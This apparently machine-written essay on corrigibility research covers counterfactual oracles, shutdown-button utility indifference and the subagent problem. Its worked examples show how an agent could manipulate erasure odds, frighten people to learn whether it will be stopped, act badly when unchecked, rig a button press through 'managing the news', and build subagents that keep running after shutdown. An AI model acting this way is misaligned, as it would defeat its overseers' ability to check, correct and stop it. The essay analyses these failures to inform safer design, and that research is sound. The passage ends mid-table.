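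Systems that forecast the same thing also need to share a random draw. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a commenter imagined several groups building oracles for the stock market, each with its own random number generator. Suppose each generator erases 1 answer in 100. When one oracle's answer is erased, investors still read another's 99 times out of 100, so the erased episodes no longer show a market without forecasts. The commenter feared that the oracles would learn from each other's influence and come to make manipulative predictions. A shared draw that erases all the answers together would prevent this, although a leak from it would expose every oracle.

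### What the agent gains by changing the odds

Let V be the oracle's expected score under erasure, so that its expected reward is P(E)V. Suppose P(E) is 0.01 and a perfect forecast scores 1. Honest forecasting then earns an expected reward of 0.01 per question, or 1 if the oracle also forces erasure. Forcing erasure multiplies the reward by 1/P(E), here 100, so the oracle could give up almost 99% of its score to do it and still gain. An oracle that can only double the chance of erasure gains if it keeps more than half its score.

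Under the negative squared error, even the best answer has an average loss equal to the residual variance, the average squared distance between F and its mean. If the residual variance is 4, honest forecasting has an expected reward of 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04. An oracle that prevents erasure gets 0, which is better.

If an oracle forces erasure, the operators have no answers to read and will soon ask why. Preventing erasure is harder to notice, because the operators then get an answer every time and already expected one 99 times out of 100. Even with an honest device, 100 questions pass without an erasure about 37% of the time, and the operators would have to wait for about 300 before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. In the meantime, the oracle's score doesn't depend on any of the answers they read. A score that is always positive therefore leads to the failure that is easier to notice,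 although whatever the oracle does to force the erasures might itself be harmful.

A designer can pick the sign of the score without noticing. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that −(F − o)² differs from the scoring rule S_g with g(o) = o² only by the term F², which the oracle cannot influence, so both rules favour the same answer. But the oracle's incentive about erasure can differ between them. If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, the best answer under both rules is 15, with an expected score of 225 under S_g and −25 under −(F − o)². The oracle therefore gains by causing erasures under S_g and by preventing them under −(F − o)².

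The designer could cancel the incentive by adding a constant c to the score, but would need to know V in advance to choose c. The expected reward becomes P(E)(V + c), which is zero for every value of P(E) if c = −V. In the example with a residual variance of 4, the right constant is 4. If the variance is really 3, however, V + c is 1, and the oracle again earns 0.01 honestly and 1 by forcing erasure. If it is 5, V + c is −1 and the oracle gains by preventing erasure. So the designer has to know how uncertain the oracle will be about each question, given everything the oracle knows. This is hard to know, since people consult an oracle because it knows more than they do. The variance can also change. If the oracle finds a document that settles the value of F, the variance falls to 0 and the constant of 4 becomes a pure reward for erasure. Under S_g the best expected score is g(E(F|E)), so the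 designer would need to know the answer before asking the question. Another choice of g wouldn't help, because a strictly convex function cannot be constant.

Armstrong's correction for utility indifference uses the agent's own probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to know them, and it makes a separate correction for every history up to the random event. Applied directly to an oracle, it would make every answer, good or bad, worth zero on average, because the history up to the draw includes the answer and the correction would subtract that answer's own expected score. The constant must instead be calculated before the oracle answers, from the score it expects for its best answer. The honest answer then has an expected reward of zero, and a worse answer has a negative one. Preventing erasure and writing anything at all also has an expected reward of zero, so the oracle has no reason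 to interfere with the device but also no reason to leave it alone.

An oracle may be able to change the odds without going near the device. If the rules let it mark an answer as urgent, and urgent answers skip the draw, it can reduce P(E) to zero by marking them all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a model might try to influence how often people ask it for predictions. Another possibility, raised in the discussion of random training episodes, is that an oracle that cares only about its present score might arrange for somebody to run many "luckier" copies of it, which are almost certain to score well, because it would then probably be one of them. The same trick could work on erasure. If one original faces a 1% chance of erasure and 99 copies are certain to have their answers erased, a system that doesn't know which of the hundred it is should put its own chance at about 99%. The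 reply was that any such behaviour during training would be penalised, so the danger lies in a system whose learned aims differ from the ones its training rewarded.

### When the agent can only predict the branch

An oracle that knows people will read its answer has nothing to gain from honesty, so what they read depends on habit, chance or some leftover aim. Partial knowledge does less damage. In the earlier example, honesty was worth an extra 0.008 at P(E) = 0.01. If a clue lowers the oracle's estimate of P(E) to one in a million, honesty is worth an extra 0.0000008. A perfect maximiser would still answer honestly, since any positive difference is enough, but a trained system that maximises reward only roughly might not.

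Even a question's topic can be a clue. If operators understandably exempt questions about medical emergencies from erasure, an oracle that recognises such a question can predict that its answer won't be scored. The guarantee then fails for the questions where a harmful answer would do the most damage.

An oracle has no reason to look for such clues, but some agents do. *Stop button: towards a causal solution* proposes to score an AI in two imagined situations. In one, people will at some point want to stop it, and it scores for letting them. In the other, they never will, and it scores for doing its task. A commenter pointed out that an agent unsure which situation it is in has a strong reason to find out, and that it can do so quickly by frightening people and watching whether they go for the button. If they do, it shuts down; otherwise, it can do its task without preparing for both situations.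 Suppose the task is worth 10 units, preparing for both situations would use up 2 of them, and frightening everyone would reduce the total by half a unit. The agent then saves 1.5 units by frightening people when the coin has come up in favour of the task.

The post's author agreed that the agent has an incentive to find out. He answered that training should include people who decide to stop the AI only later, and should never let people's wishes depend on anything the AI can change. The second rule preserves independence, because frightening people no longer changes the outcome, but it doesn't preserve secrecy if frightening them still reveals the outcome. The author also argued that an agent wouldn't need to frighten anyone, because people who want to press an accessible button will simply press it. An easily reached button would then be the agent's best source of information, and a harmless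 one. The commenter was not convinced that training could produce an agent that holds such beliefs about people and keeps holding them in the real world.

Christiano's supervision scheme assumes that an autonomous system cannot predict a coin flip. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. It consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, which has a small probability, say 0.001%. At this rate, machines that make a million decisions a day would need about ten human judgements a day. The person may take a long time to reply, but in every case the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. The coin must be unpredictable because a system that knew it would come up tails would have to predict a judgement in a situation it knew to be impossible.

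*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a scheme in which people label a random subset of the system's decisions and use them for further training, picking the subset only after the system has decided. If the system cannot predict the selection, the scheme guarantees that its conduct will not differ noticeably between the decisions people check and the rest. In symbols, P(bad decision | checked) = P(bad decision | unchecked), because the selection is independent of everything the system knew when it decided. *Counterfactual Oracles* links this scheme to Armstrong's design, in which erasure means that the episode has been randomly selected for training.

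A small leak is enough to break the equation. Suppose people check 1% of decisions, and some clue reveals in advance that half of the unchecked ones won't be checked. The system could then behave badly in 49.5% of all cases without any check catching it. Even a perfectly unpredictable draw only limits how often the system behaves badly. If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the true rate of bad decisions is probably below 1%, but a system that does one disastrous thing in a million decisions has a 99% chance of doing it unchecked. Christiano's guarantee is therefore much stronger for everyday quality than for a single irreversible act.

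### How likely the judged branch should be

Designers have often made the judged branch extremely rare. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can give an agent strange beliefs.

Bayes' theorem shows why. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to living in a simulation where X is always 0, and otherwise accepts the designers' odds. If the designers set P(X = 0) at 0.01, the probability of the simulation given X = 0 is about 1 in 10,000. If they set P(X = 0) at one in a million, the probability of the simulation rises to about 50%. At one in a billion, the odds in the coin version of the shutdown button, it is 99.9%. An agent that plans as if X = 0 would then plan almost entirely for the simulation, and its designers don't know what it expects to find there. The problem is far worse for the off-switch that fails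 only once in about 10¹⁰⁰ cases.

*Counterfactual Oracles* describes how an oracle could conclude that it is in a simulation whose operators will alter its training signal at a particular moment, and then give an answer that serves those operators instead of the people who asked. A small P(E) gives this hypothesis more weight if erasure is more likely under it than under the designers' account.

Designers could try to rule out strange hypotheses by giving the agent a very confident model of the world, but Christiano expected this to go wrong quickly. *JFK was not assassinated* gives the example of an agent that must assign zero probability to Kennedy's assassination. The agent keeps looking for another explanation of the evidence, and will probably conclude that an unrepeatable, physically undetectable miracle killed him. It then expects almost the same future as everyone else, so the forced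 disbelief has almost no practical effect.

Christiano was more concerned that the agent's behaviour would depend on what people do in very rare cases, such as panicking after a failed press. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility if it carries on, none if someone pulls the plug, and a 70% chance that someone will pull the plug after a failed press. The agent plans only for the case where the press fails, and in that case a press lowers its expected utility by 7 units. This gives it an incentive to keep people from pressing the button, an incentive the design was supposed to remove. Operators could practise staying calm if presses failed often enough, but a button that fails one time in ten is a poor safety device.

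Oracles have a similar problem that is easier to manage, because people can decide in advance what to do after an erasure. In his *Contest* for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong (2019) gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The operators promise that if they don't see the answer, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare their results. The oracle forecasts which team would most consistently do better. Keeping such promises costs money. If each erasure costs $100,000, a P(E) of 0.01 adds $1,000 to the average cost of a question, and a P(E) of 0.1 adds $10,000. A participant in the contest's discussion suggested compensating clients from "erasure insurance", which is affordable because erasures are rare.

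Rare erasures also make learning slow. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle learns only from erased episodes, so a system that needs 1,000 of them must answer about 100,000 questions at P(E) = 0.01, and about 100 million at Christiano's 0.001%. An oracle that forecasts one share price a day at P(E) = 0.01 would need about 270 years. During that time, people would be reading answers from a system that has hardly begun to learn and might produce a harmful answer by accident. Learning could also go wrong if the algorithm treats the zero rewards of unerased episodes as information about the answers. Skipping those episodes in training avoids this problem.

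Christiano expected capable systems to need much less direct feedback. Someone who has heard a supervisor say "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping one without seeing many examples of dropped boxes. He still gave two reasons for keeping the probability above zero: the system needs some training data, and people who step in once a century will have forgotten what they are supposed to do. Keeping people in practice is easy, since one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

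His general advice was to condition on reasonably likely events. For an oracle, this suggests starting with frequent erasures, perhaps one answer in two while it is learning, and reducing them to one in a hundred as its forecasts improve. The operators don't have to hide these odds from the oracle, as long as it cannot foresee or influence the draw, because honest forecasting has the highest expected reward at any fixed P(E) above zero.

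## Checking whether the agent can tie the random event to other outcomes

An agent that cannot change how often X comes out as 0 may still be able to change what else happens when X is 0. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, examined this problem in 2014 for the shutdown button. It helps to start with a button that has no random event, because its failure shows what the random event is for.

The agent in Fallenstein's model acts twice. It takes a first action a, observes something, and then takes a second action b. The observation includes s, which is 1 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 if nobody has. As before, the designers want the agent to pursue u unless somebody presses the button, and v from then on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to achieve this with the following utility function:

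U = u, if s = 0

U = v − E[v | s = 1; a] + E[u | s = 0; a], if s = 1

Here E[u | s = 0; a] is the value of u that the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. After a press, the agent gives up what it expected from v and receives what it would have expected from u without the press. Both corrections depend only on a, so they can't affect the choice of b. An agent that sees a press therefore picks the b that is best for v.

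To find out how the agent chooses a, take the two cases separately. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[u | s = 0; a]. If somebody does, it expects

E[v | s = 1; a] − E[v | s = 1; a] + E[u | s = 0; a] = E[u | s = 0; a]

Weighting each case by its probability gives

E[U; a] = P(s = 0; a) E[u | s = 0; a] + P(s = 1; a) E[u | s = 0; a] = E[u | s = 0; a]

The agent values the two cases equally, so the probability of a press doesn't affect its expected utility, and it will give up nothing merely to change that probability. But it now chooses its first action exactly as if it pursued u and was certain that nobody would press the button.

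### The infinite improbability drive

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 unit of u and has one chance in 100 million of winning a million units. Its expected value is 1,000,000/100,000,000 − 1 = −0.99, so it is a bad buy. Now suppose the agent buys the ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so E[u | s = 0; a] is 1,000,000 − 1 = 999,999. The agent prefers this plan to doing nothing, and would pay almost a million units for the device.

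Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the paper's authors, called this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The agent knows that the ticket will almost certainly lose, but it acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen by arranging for the button to be pressed if it doesn't. When the ticket loses, the device presses the button, and the agent receives compensation based on the only case without a press, the one where the ticket won. The agent then shuts itself down, and its operators are left with a worthless ticket.

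Soares and colleagues give a smaller example, in which the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 units, but building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads. For the same reason, the agent has a motive to prevent some presses. If an arm already presses the button on heads, leaving it is worth nothing and removing it is worth 5.

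People near the button can serve the same purpose as the arm. If operators tend to shut the agent down after events it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that somebody presses the button for it.

The exploit also works without the compensation. Arbital's page on Armstrong's method describes an agent that always gives a weight of 0.75 to its expected u if the button isn't pressed and 0.25 to its expected v if it is. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which is very bad according to u. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%. Likewise, if it commits to pressing the button whenever its lottery ticket loses, it treats the ticket as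 having a 75% chance of winning.

In both designs, the agent estimates what the world is probably like, given that nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) shows how expensive such a policy can be. In its example, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher asks for the money only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and it wouldn't.

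An evidential agent that receives the request reasons that paying means there is no scandal, so it would lose $100 million instead of $150 million. It therefore pays, even though paying doesn't prevent scandals. An agent that always refuses loses $600,000 on average, while one that pays loses about $100.2 million. One commenter noted that an agent that knew of the scheme in advance would send the researcher's emails to its spam folder, which is also a way of managing the news.

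A better decision theory would correct the shareholder's mistake but not that of the agent with the button, whose mistake is in its utility function. Even an agent that rates actions only by what they cause would build the lottery device, because building it really does increase the compensation. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove the mistake. One would ask how the coin would have landed if something had stopped the button from working, instead of how it probably landed given that nobody pressed the button. A broken button is not evidence of how the coin landed, so the arm would be worth no more than the 5 units that watching is worth.

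### What the random event repairs

Armstrong's random event does this with a physical device. He pointed out to Fallenstein that the paper had left it out. Since a press now changes the agent's goals only if X = 1, Fallenstein rewrote the utility function roughly as follows:

U = u, if s = 0 or X = 0

U = v − E[v | s = 1, X = 1; a] + E[u | s = 1, X = 0; a], if s = 1 and X = 1

There are now three cases. Without a press, the agent expects E[u | s = 0; a]. After a failed press, it expects E[u | s = 1, X = 0; a]. After a successful one, the two terms in v cancel on average and leave E[u | s = 1, X = 0; a] again. The total is

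E[U; a] = P(s = 0; a) E[u | s = 0; a] + P(s = 1; a) E[u | s = 1, X = 0; a]

This is the expected value of u under a distorted probability distribution, which Fallenstein calls q:

q(·; a) = P(s = 0; a) P(· | s = 0; a) + P(s = 1; a) P(· | s = 1, X = 0; a)

The dot stands for any outcome. The distribution q moves all the probability of a successful press to a failed press. Suppose that somebody presses the button with probability 0.2, and that X = 0 with probability 0.01.

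| Case | Actual probability | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Somebody presses and X = 0, so the agent keeps u | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Somebody presses and X = 1, so the agent changes to v | 0.198 | 0 |

The chance of a press is still 0.2, but the agent treats a failed press as 100 times more likely than it is.

The lottery device is now useless. If the ticket wins, nobody presses the button and the agent has 999,999 units. If it loses, the device presses the button, and in the case where the press fails, the agent still holds a losing ticket worth −1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

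0.00000001 × 999,999 − 0.99999999 × 1 = −0.99

This is the same as the value of the ticket without the device.

### Ties that leave the odds alone

The repair depends on X being independent of the lottery. If the agent can influence X, the exploit returns. The agent makes sure somebody presses the button, then builds a device that sets X to 1 unless the ticket wins. A press now fails only if the ticket has won, so the agent again values the plan at 999,999.

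Fallenstein therefore assumed that X is independent of everything else. Let y stand for whatever the agent observes besides s and X. The condition is

P(X = 0 | s, y; a) = P(X = 0)

for every s, every y and every first action a. (Fallenstein's own formula sets the joint probability of s, X and y equal to the probability of X, but the surrounding text describes this condition.) Fallenstein could not find an improbability drive that works under it, and left open whether one could prove that none exists.

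Within the two-action model, a short calculation gives a partial proof. If X is independent of y, learning that X = 0 doesn't change the probabilities of y, so

q(s = 1, y; a) = P(s = 1; a) P(y | s = 1, X = 0; a) = P(s = 1; a) P(y | s = 1; a) = P(s = 1, y; a)

The distribution q already agrees with the true one when nobody presses the button. So q is wrong only about X in the model, and the agent cannot make a lottery win or a missed asteroid look more likely than it is. However, the proof covers only things that X doesn't affect, which leaves out how people may react to a failed press and any money somebody may pay out according to X.

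The condition is also stricter than it may look. Suppose a machine draws a number from 0 to 99, and X = 0 if the number is 0. A lottery uses a similar machine, and a ticket that costs 1 unit pays 50 if the lottery's number is 0, so the ticket is worth 50/100 − 1 = −0.50. Now suppose the agent can rewire the equipment before either draw so that the lottery's number also determines X. Either way, X = 0 one time in 100, so X is unriggable and a record of its past outcomes would look normal. But after the rewiring, the ticket wins whenever X = 0, so an agent that can ensure a press values the ticket at 50 − 1 = 49.

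A fixed probability does limit what the agent can gain from such a tie. By Bayes' theorem,

P(win | X = 0) ≤ P(win) / P(X = 0)

If X = 0 one time in 100, the agent can at most make a one-in-100-million ticket look like a one-in-a-million ticket, which would only break even with a prize of a million units. If X = 0 one time in a billion, this limit disappears and the ticket can look certain to win. This is another reason to follow Christiano's advice not to judge an agent by extremely rare events.

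Some ties exist without any effort by the agent. In Armstrong's story about the button, X = 0 when a wire fails to carry the signal. Suppose the wire fails once in a million presses and nine out of ten failures happen during thunderstorms. An agent that expects somebody to press the button will plan as if there were a 90% chance of a thunderstorm. An auditor should therefore ask what else tends to differ when X = 0, such as the weather, the power supply or the load on a computer, and whether the agent could create other ties.

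### Bets the agent will almost surely lose

Even if X has no such ties, the agent still acts on the wrong probability for X itself. Fallenstein illustrates this with a bet in which X = 0 has a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. The agent approaches a businessperson ten times as rich as itself and promises to make sure that somebody presses its button. If X = 1, the agent will hand over everything it owns. If X = 0, the businessperson will hand over everything to the agent.

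Suppose the agent owns a million units and offers to bet them against the businessperson's ten million that a press will fail. The businessperson agrees, because a gain of a million is practically certain. The agent's true expected result is a loss of almost exactly a million. But under q a press always fails, so the agent values the bet at ten million, makes it and loses everything.

Fallenstein also considered a variant of the utility function that avoids conditioning on a press the agent has made impossible, but found that it leads to the same bet. Soares and colleagues also acknowledge that Armstrong's version still leads agents to take bad gambles.

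Besides costing money, the bet gives the agent a strong motive to get the button pressed, because it is worth ten million to the agent if somebody presses the button and nothing if nobody does.

A bet on X ties X to another outcome, the agent's wealth. Guarding the source of randomness doesn't prevent this, because the bet is paid out after the draw. The operators could keep the result secret, but after a press, anyone who can see whether the agent has changed its behaviour can work out X.

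### Acting as if an event could not happen

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of conduct effective disbelief, and their Theorem 13 explains where it comes from. Let Z be an unriggable event, and take an agent that maximises a reward R but is convinced that Z cannot happen. It removes from each full history h the share of probability that belongs to Z, then scales up what is left so that the total is 1 again. The value it gives to a policy π is

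V(π) = Σ_h R(h) I_¬Z(h) μ(h | π) / P(¬Z)

where ¬Z means that Z does not happen. Now take a second agent with accurate beliefs, whose reward is a constant c if Z happens and R if it doesn't. It values the same policy at

c P(Z) + P(¬Z) V(π)

If Z is unriggable, no policy can change P(Z) or P(¬Z). As long as P(¬Z) is above zero, the second agent's values are the first's multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Both agents therefore rank all policies in the same order and behave identically. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved this as a way to produce the behaviour on purpose.

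The proof fails if the agent can influence whether Z happens. Suppose Z has a probability of 0.99 and c = 0. Policy A earns 10 if Z doesn't happen, and policy B earns 6. Both agents prefer A, the disbelieving agent by 10 to 6 and the accurate agent by 0.10 to 0.06. But if B also raises the chance that Z doesn't happen from 0.01 to 0.05, the accurate agent values B at 0.30 and switches to it, while the disbelieving agent stays with A.

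The first button design is dangerous in a different way, because it makes the agent disbelieve in a press, which the agent can cause. The agent can therefore arrange for the button to be pressed whenever a bad outcome occurs, and then ignore all those outcomes. In Armstrong's design, an agent that knows somebody will press the button disbelieves in X = 1 instead. Unlike c, its compensation depends on its first action, but it still ranks its actions as if X = 1 were impossible. If the agent can't influence X or tie it to anything, the lottery trick no longer works, but the agent will still bet against X = 1 at any odds.

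### Whether designers can tolerate the bets

Some systems are designed to act on false odds. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the wristband robot's reward is zero whenever no human checks the guest, so it acts as if somebody always will. Judging guests by their looks is then worth 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a point per guest, because half the guests are adults who buy a drink and the robot misjudges a third of all guests. Giving everyone a wristband is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The same false odds that stop the robot from giving everyone a wristband would also lead it to bet a month's takings that the next guest will be checked, and it would lose that bet 99 times out of 100. But a robot that can only hand out wristbands and drinks has no way to bet, and neither does an oracle that can act only by giving its answer.

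An agent that trades, signs contracts or manages other people's property can tie X to other outcomes. Forbidding it to bet on X is the sort of repair that Soares and colleagues argue against. An agent that still wants the forbidden result will look for a way around the rule, and they think it unwise to run such a search even if one expects it to fail. They compare such repairs to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. The objection is especially strong here because any decision whose result depends on X can serve as a bet. For example, an agent that expects a button press might sign a cheap contract with a ruinous penalty that applies only if its goals change.

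Making X = 0 more likely would reduce the distortion. After a press, the agent overweights failure by a factor of 1/P(X = 0), which is 10¹⁰⁰ in Fallenstein's example but only 10 if one press in ten fails. In the latter case, the agent would still bet everything it owned on failure, but the businessperson would run a real risk of having to pay.

Other repairs do without the random event. One, which Armstrong and O'Rourke describe for an agent that changes from a reward R to a reward R′ at a set time, calculates the compensation from the history h that has actually occurred:

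C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

The first term is the most the agent could still have expected from R after that history, and the second is what it expects from R′. The agent provably acts in the best way for R before the change and for R′ after it. In the button example, this removes the incentive to manage the news. If the coin has landed tails, u is worth nothing from then on, so pressing the button brings no compensation for heads, and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

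Readers of *Corrigibility* found much the same repair when they discussed the paper online. More recently, a forum writer came up with it independently and thought it fully solved the narrow problem of switching an agent from one utility function to another. Koen Holtman, who has worked on later indifference methods, draws a similar distinction in comments on another author's draft. He stresses that Soares and colleagues proved their own design manages the news, whereas Armstrong's 2017 work contains a correct design.

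The agent still plans as if it would go on pursuing u after a press, and somebody can exploit that, so "correct" seems fair only as far as managing the news is concerned. In the online discussion, one participant tried a deal on a version of the agent that calculates compensation by imagining that something overrides the button's signal. The agent gives up 1 unit of u now and gets 2 back if the signal doesn't read "press". A press is certain, so the agent will lose its unit. It accepts anyway, because it imagines a case where the signal reads "no press" and it comes out 1 unit ahead. If it gets the 2 units only when people don't physically press the button, it refuses, because they still press it in the imagined case.

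The reply conceded the point and suggested making the agent act as if nobody could base a payment on the signal, but called this difficult to set up and "horribly hacky". Arbital's page raises another doubt, about a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor that also involves an imagined override. An agent that ignores the real connections between the button and the rest of the world may give the actual world a probability close to zero. For instance, if it sees an operator walk over and press the button, it has to plan for a world in which the operator did this and yet the button was never pressed.

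## Checking what successors and subagents may do

A rule about one agent's utility or answers doesn't automatically apply to a program that agent writes, a machine it sets running or a person it hires. *The subagent problem is really hard* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how general this problem is. Whatever an agent's goal is, another agent with the same goal will usually help to achieve it. An agent limited to a fixed number of computer cycles can use them to build a second agent with the same goal and no limit. An agent content with a modest result can build one that maximises. An oracle can stay in its sealed box while it arranges for an unboxed copy.

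### A subagent that outlives the button

Suppose the button works only if X = 1, which has a 99% probability, and somebody is certain to press it. The agent then plans entirely for the branch where X = 0, in which it expects 10 units of u. It can also write a program to take over some of its work. This would add 1 unit of u in that branch and use up 0.5, so the agent writes the program. Somebody then presses the button. If X = 1, as is almost certain, the agent changes its goal to v and shuts down, but the program has no button and keeps pursuing u.

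A better v would not prevent this. Suppose v is 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if a subagent keeps running. After a successful press, the agent receives v, minus the v it expected after its first action, plus the u it expected from a failed press.

| | No subagent | Subagent |
|---|---|---|
| v after a successful press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Minus the v it expected | 0 | +1,000 |
| Plus the u it expected after a failed press | 10 | 10.5 |
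| Total | 10 | 10.5 |

The harm lowers v by 1,000, but it also lowers the expected v that the formula subtracts, so the two reductions cancel and only the gain of 0.5 remains. If v covered only the original agent, the first two rows would both be zero and the totals would be the same. Extending v to subagents therefore does not affect whether the agent builds one.

If v covers subagents, that does affect what the agent does after the press. The correction is then a fixed number, so the agent chooses whatever is best for v and will switch the program off if it can. But it wrote the program while planning for X = 0, when adding a stop command would not have been worth losing even 0.01 units.

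An obedient program can be a bad investment. The agent plans for the branch in which somebody presses the button and the agent carries on working. A program that stopped at every press would add nothing in that branch and waste the 0.5 it cost. A program with its own separate random event would stop 99 times in 100, so it would be worth 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49. Only a program that reads the same X as the agent would keep its full value, because it would ignore the press whenever the agent did. Designers who want obedient subagents should therefore let them share X, but must also give the agent a reason to pay for the connection.

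Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this result for the design without a random event. They compare two initial actions. The first is better by ε according to u if nobody presses the button, and the second is better by δ according to v if somebody does. The agent always prefers the first, however small ε and however large δ. In their example, an agent starting a construction project writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't give up even a moment of computing time to do so. Leaving out the safe halt raises its compensation by ε, so the agent counts the omission as a gain even if somebody shuts it down.

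The agent will build a stoppable subagent if that takes fewer resources than an unstoppable one, and it has no preference if both take the same, so the theorem doesn't show that it prefers unstoppable subagents. Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between two of their requirements, that the agent act exactly like a maximiser of u until somebody presses the button and that it keep whatever it builds stoppable. A true maximiser of u wouldn't spend resources on a stop command. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would be no better, because it might spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

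They also remark, without a derivation, that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure. Fallenstein's formula for the button with a random event doesn't support this, because v cancels there as it does in the table. Calculating the compensation from the history that has actually occurred stops an agent from managing the news, but it doesn't help here. Once the program exists, the agent could have expected 1 more unit of u by carrying on, so its compensation is 1 unit higher, and it gave up only 0.5 units to create the program.

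For the harm to count, v has to stay in the agent's sum. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a design in which it does. A hidden mechanism blocks the button in one rare case and presses it in another, equally rare case. The rest of the time, the button works normally. The agent's utility is q times u in the first case, (1 − q) times v in the second, and zero otherwise. Apart from the small probability that both cases share, the program is now worth

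0.5q − 1,000(1 − q)

At q = 1/2 this is about −500, so the agent doesn't build the program. If v covered only the original agent, the program would be worth 0.25 and the agent would build it.

If q is above about 0.9995, the agent builds the program again, and according to the post, a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. A lower q makes the agent less useful before the button is pressed. At q = 1/2, it pursues an average of the two goals, so it gathers resources and delays important decisions until it sees whether the button has been pressed. It also still plans only for rare cases, so it makes bad bets like those of the earlier design.

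Somebody must also decide what shutdown means for everything the agent has started. Soares and colleagues ask whether the agent should stop controlling its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or first take down a half-finished building, which would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days.

### What counts as a subagent

Designers who want v to cover subagents, or want to forbid them, need a definition of "subagent". In 2015, Armstrong thought this was almost impossible to provide. He asked whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the population might turn everybody into the AI's subagents.

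Armstrong's best attempt defined subagents as intelligences that can plan and react to events. A meteor heading for Earth should greatly change the future, but a capable planner would divert it. If an event that should have a large effect would in fact have little, that suggests a planner is present. However, an AI could program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition tests for. Other agents could also distort the test. Armstrong imagined an asteroid carrying an alien agent that will take over the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. The future would then change dramatically if there were no subagent, which could reverse the test's result.

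Armstrong (2016) argued in *Tackling the subagent problem* that an AI would exploit an imperfect definition of "subagent" by building a subagent that falls just outside it. For example, designers might try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI would have little influence on the world if it stopped. The AI could then build powerful subagents that would undo all their work if anybody destroyed the AI. As long as nobody did, the subagents could do what they liked. This escapes the counterfactual constraint because the requirement covers only what would happen if the AI stopped, which may never occur.

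The post lists several ways to control subagents without fully defining them. Designers could limit the AI's outputs to a fixed set, so that it cannot create any subagents, or limit how much influence subagents have. They could also keep the subagents' values aligned with the AI's, so that a command to die would apply to all of them, but Armstrong noted that nobody had clearly defined a goal of dying. Limiting the outputs seems the most practical for an oracle. If its answer can only be a whole number from 0 to 100, an auditor can examine what each of the 101 answers might cause.

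*Tackling the subagent problem* also tries to measure how much of an agent something is by how much information it processes. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door permanently seals the others. Clippy will be asleep when an announcement reveals the right door, but it can program a robot to go in its place. The robot has a 1% chance of getting the paperclip if it picks a door at random and a 100% chance if it listens to the announcement. Adding a human guard creates further levels of information processing. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and one with no weapon has to negotiate or deceive.

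Armstrong thought this would probably fail without some further idea. One reason to agree is that a rule against subagents that process a lot of information would push Clippy towards the robot with the bomb, which processes the least information of the three. Likewise, a device that forces an oracle's quantity F to be 10 defeats the constraint completely but needn't process any information.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong compared a robot that rolls past a button with a boulder that does the same. Neither can turn towards the button, the robot because of its program and the boulder because of its momentum. It is hard to say what "suppose it had decided to turn" would mean for either. A constraint based on what subagents could have done needs a definition of this counterfactual.

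### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

The discussion of *A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to* shows how a repair can deal with one subagent and leave room for another. The off-switch in that proposal fails only if a hidden number x is 0. If x = 0, the agent's utility is u. Otherwise it originally received a small reward that was larger the fewer actions it took. Armstrong pointed out that the agent might build a subagent to protect it from interference while it "goes to sleep". The proposal's author agreed, and changed the small reward to

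α / (1 + number of steps before the agent terminates itself)

where α is a small positive number. An agent that is sure x isn't 0 now does best to terminate itself at once, so it has no sleep to protect.

Armstrong replied that an agent that is almost, but not completely, sure might build a subagent to maximise u and then terminate itself. Suppose α is 0.001 and the agent thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that x = 0. In that case, u is worth 10 if the agent carries on and 9 if a subagent carries on in its place. Building the subagent takes one step.

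| Plan | Expected u | Expected small reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0010 |
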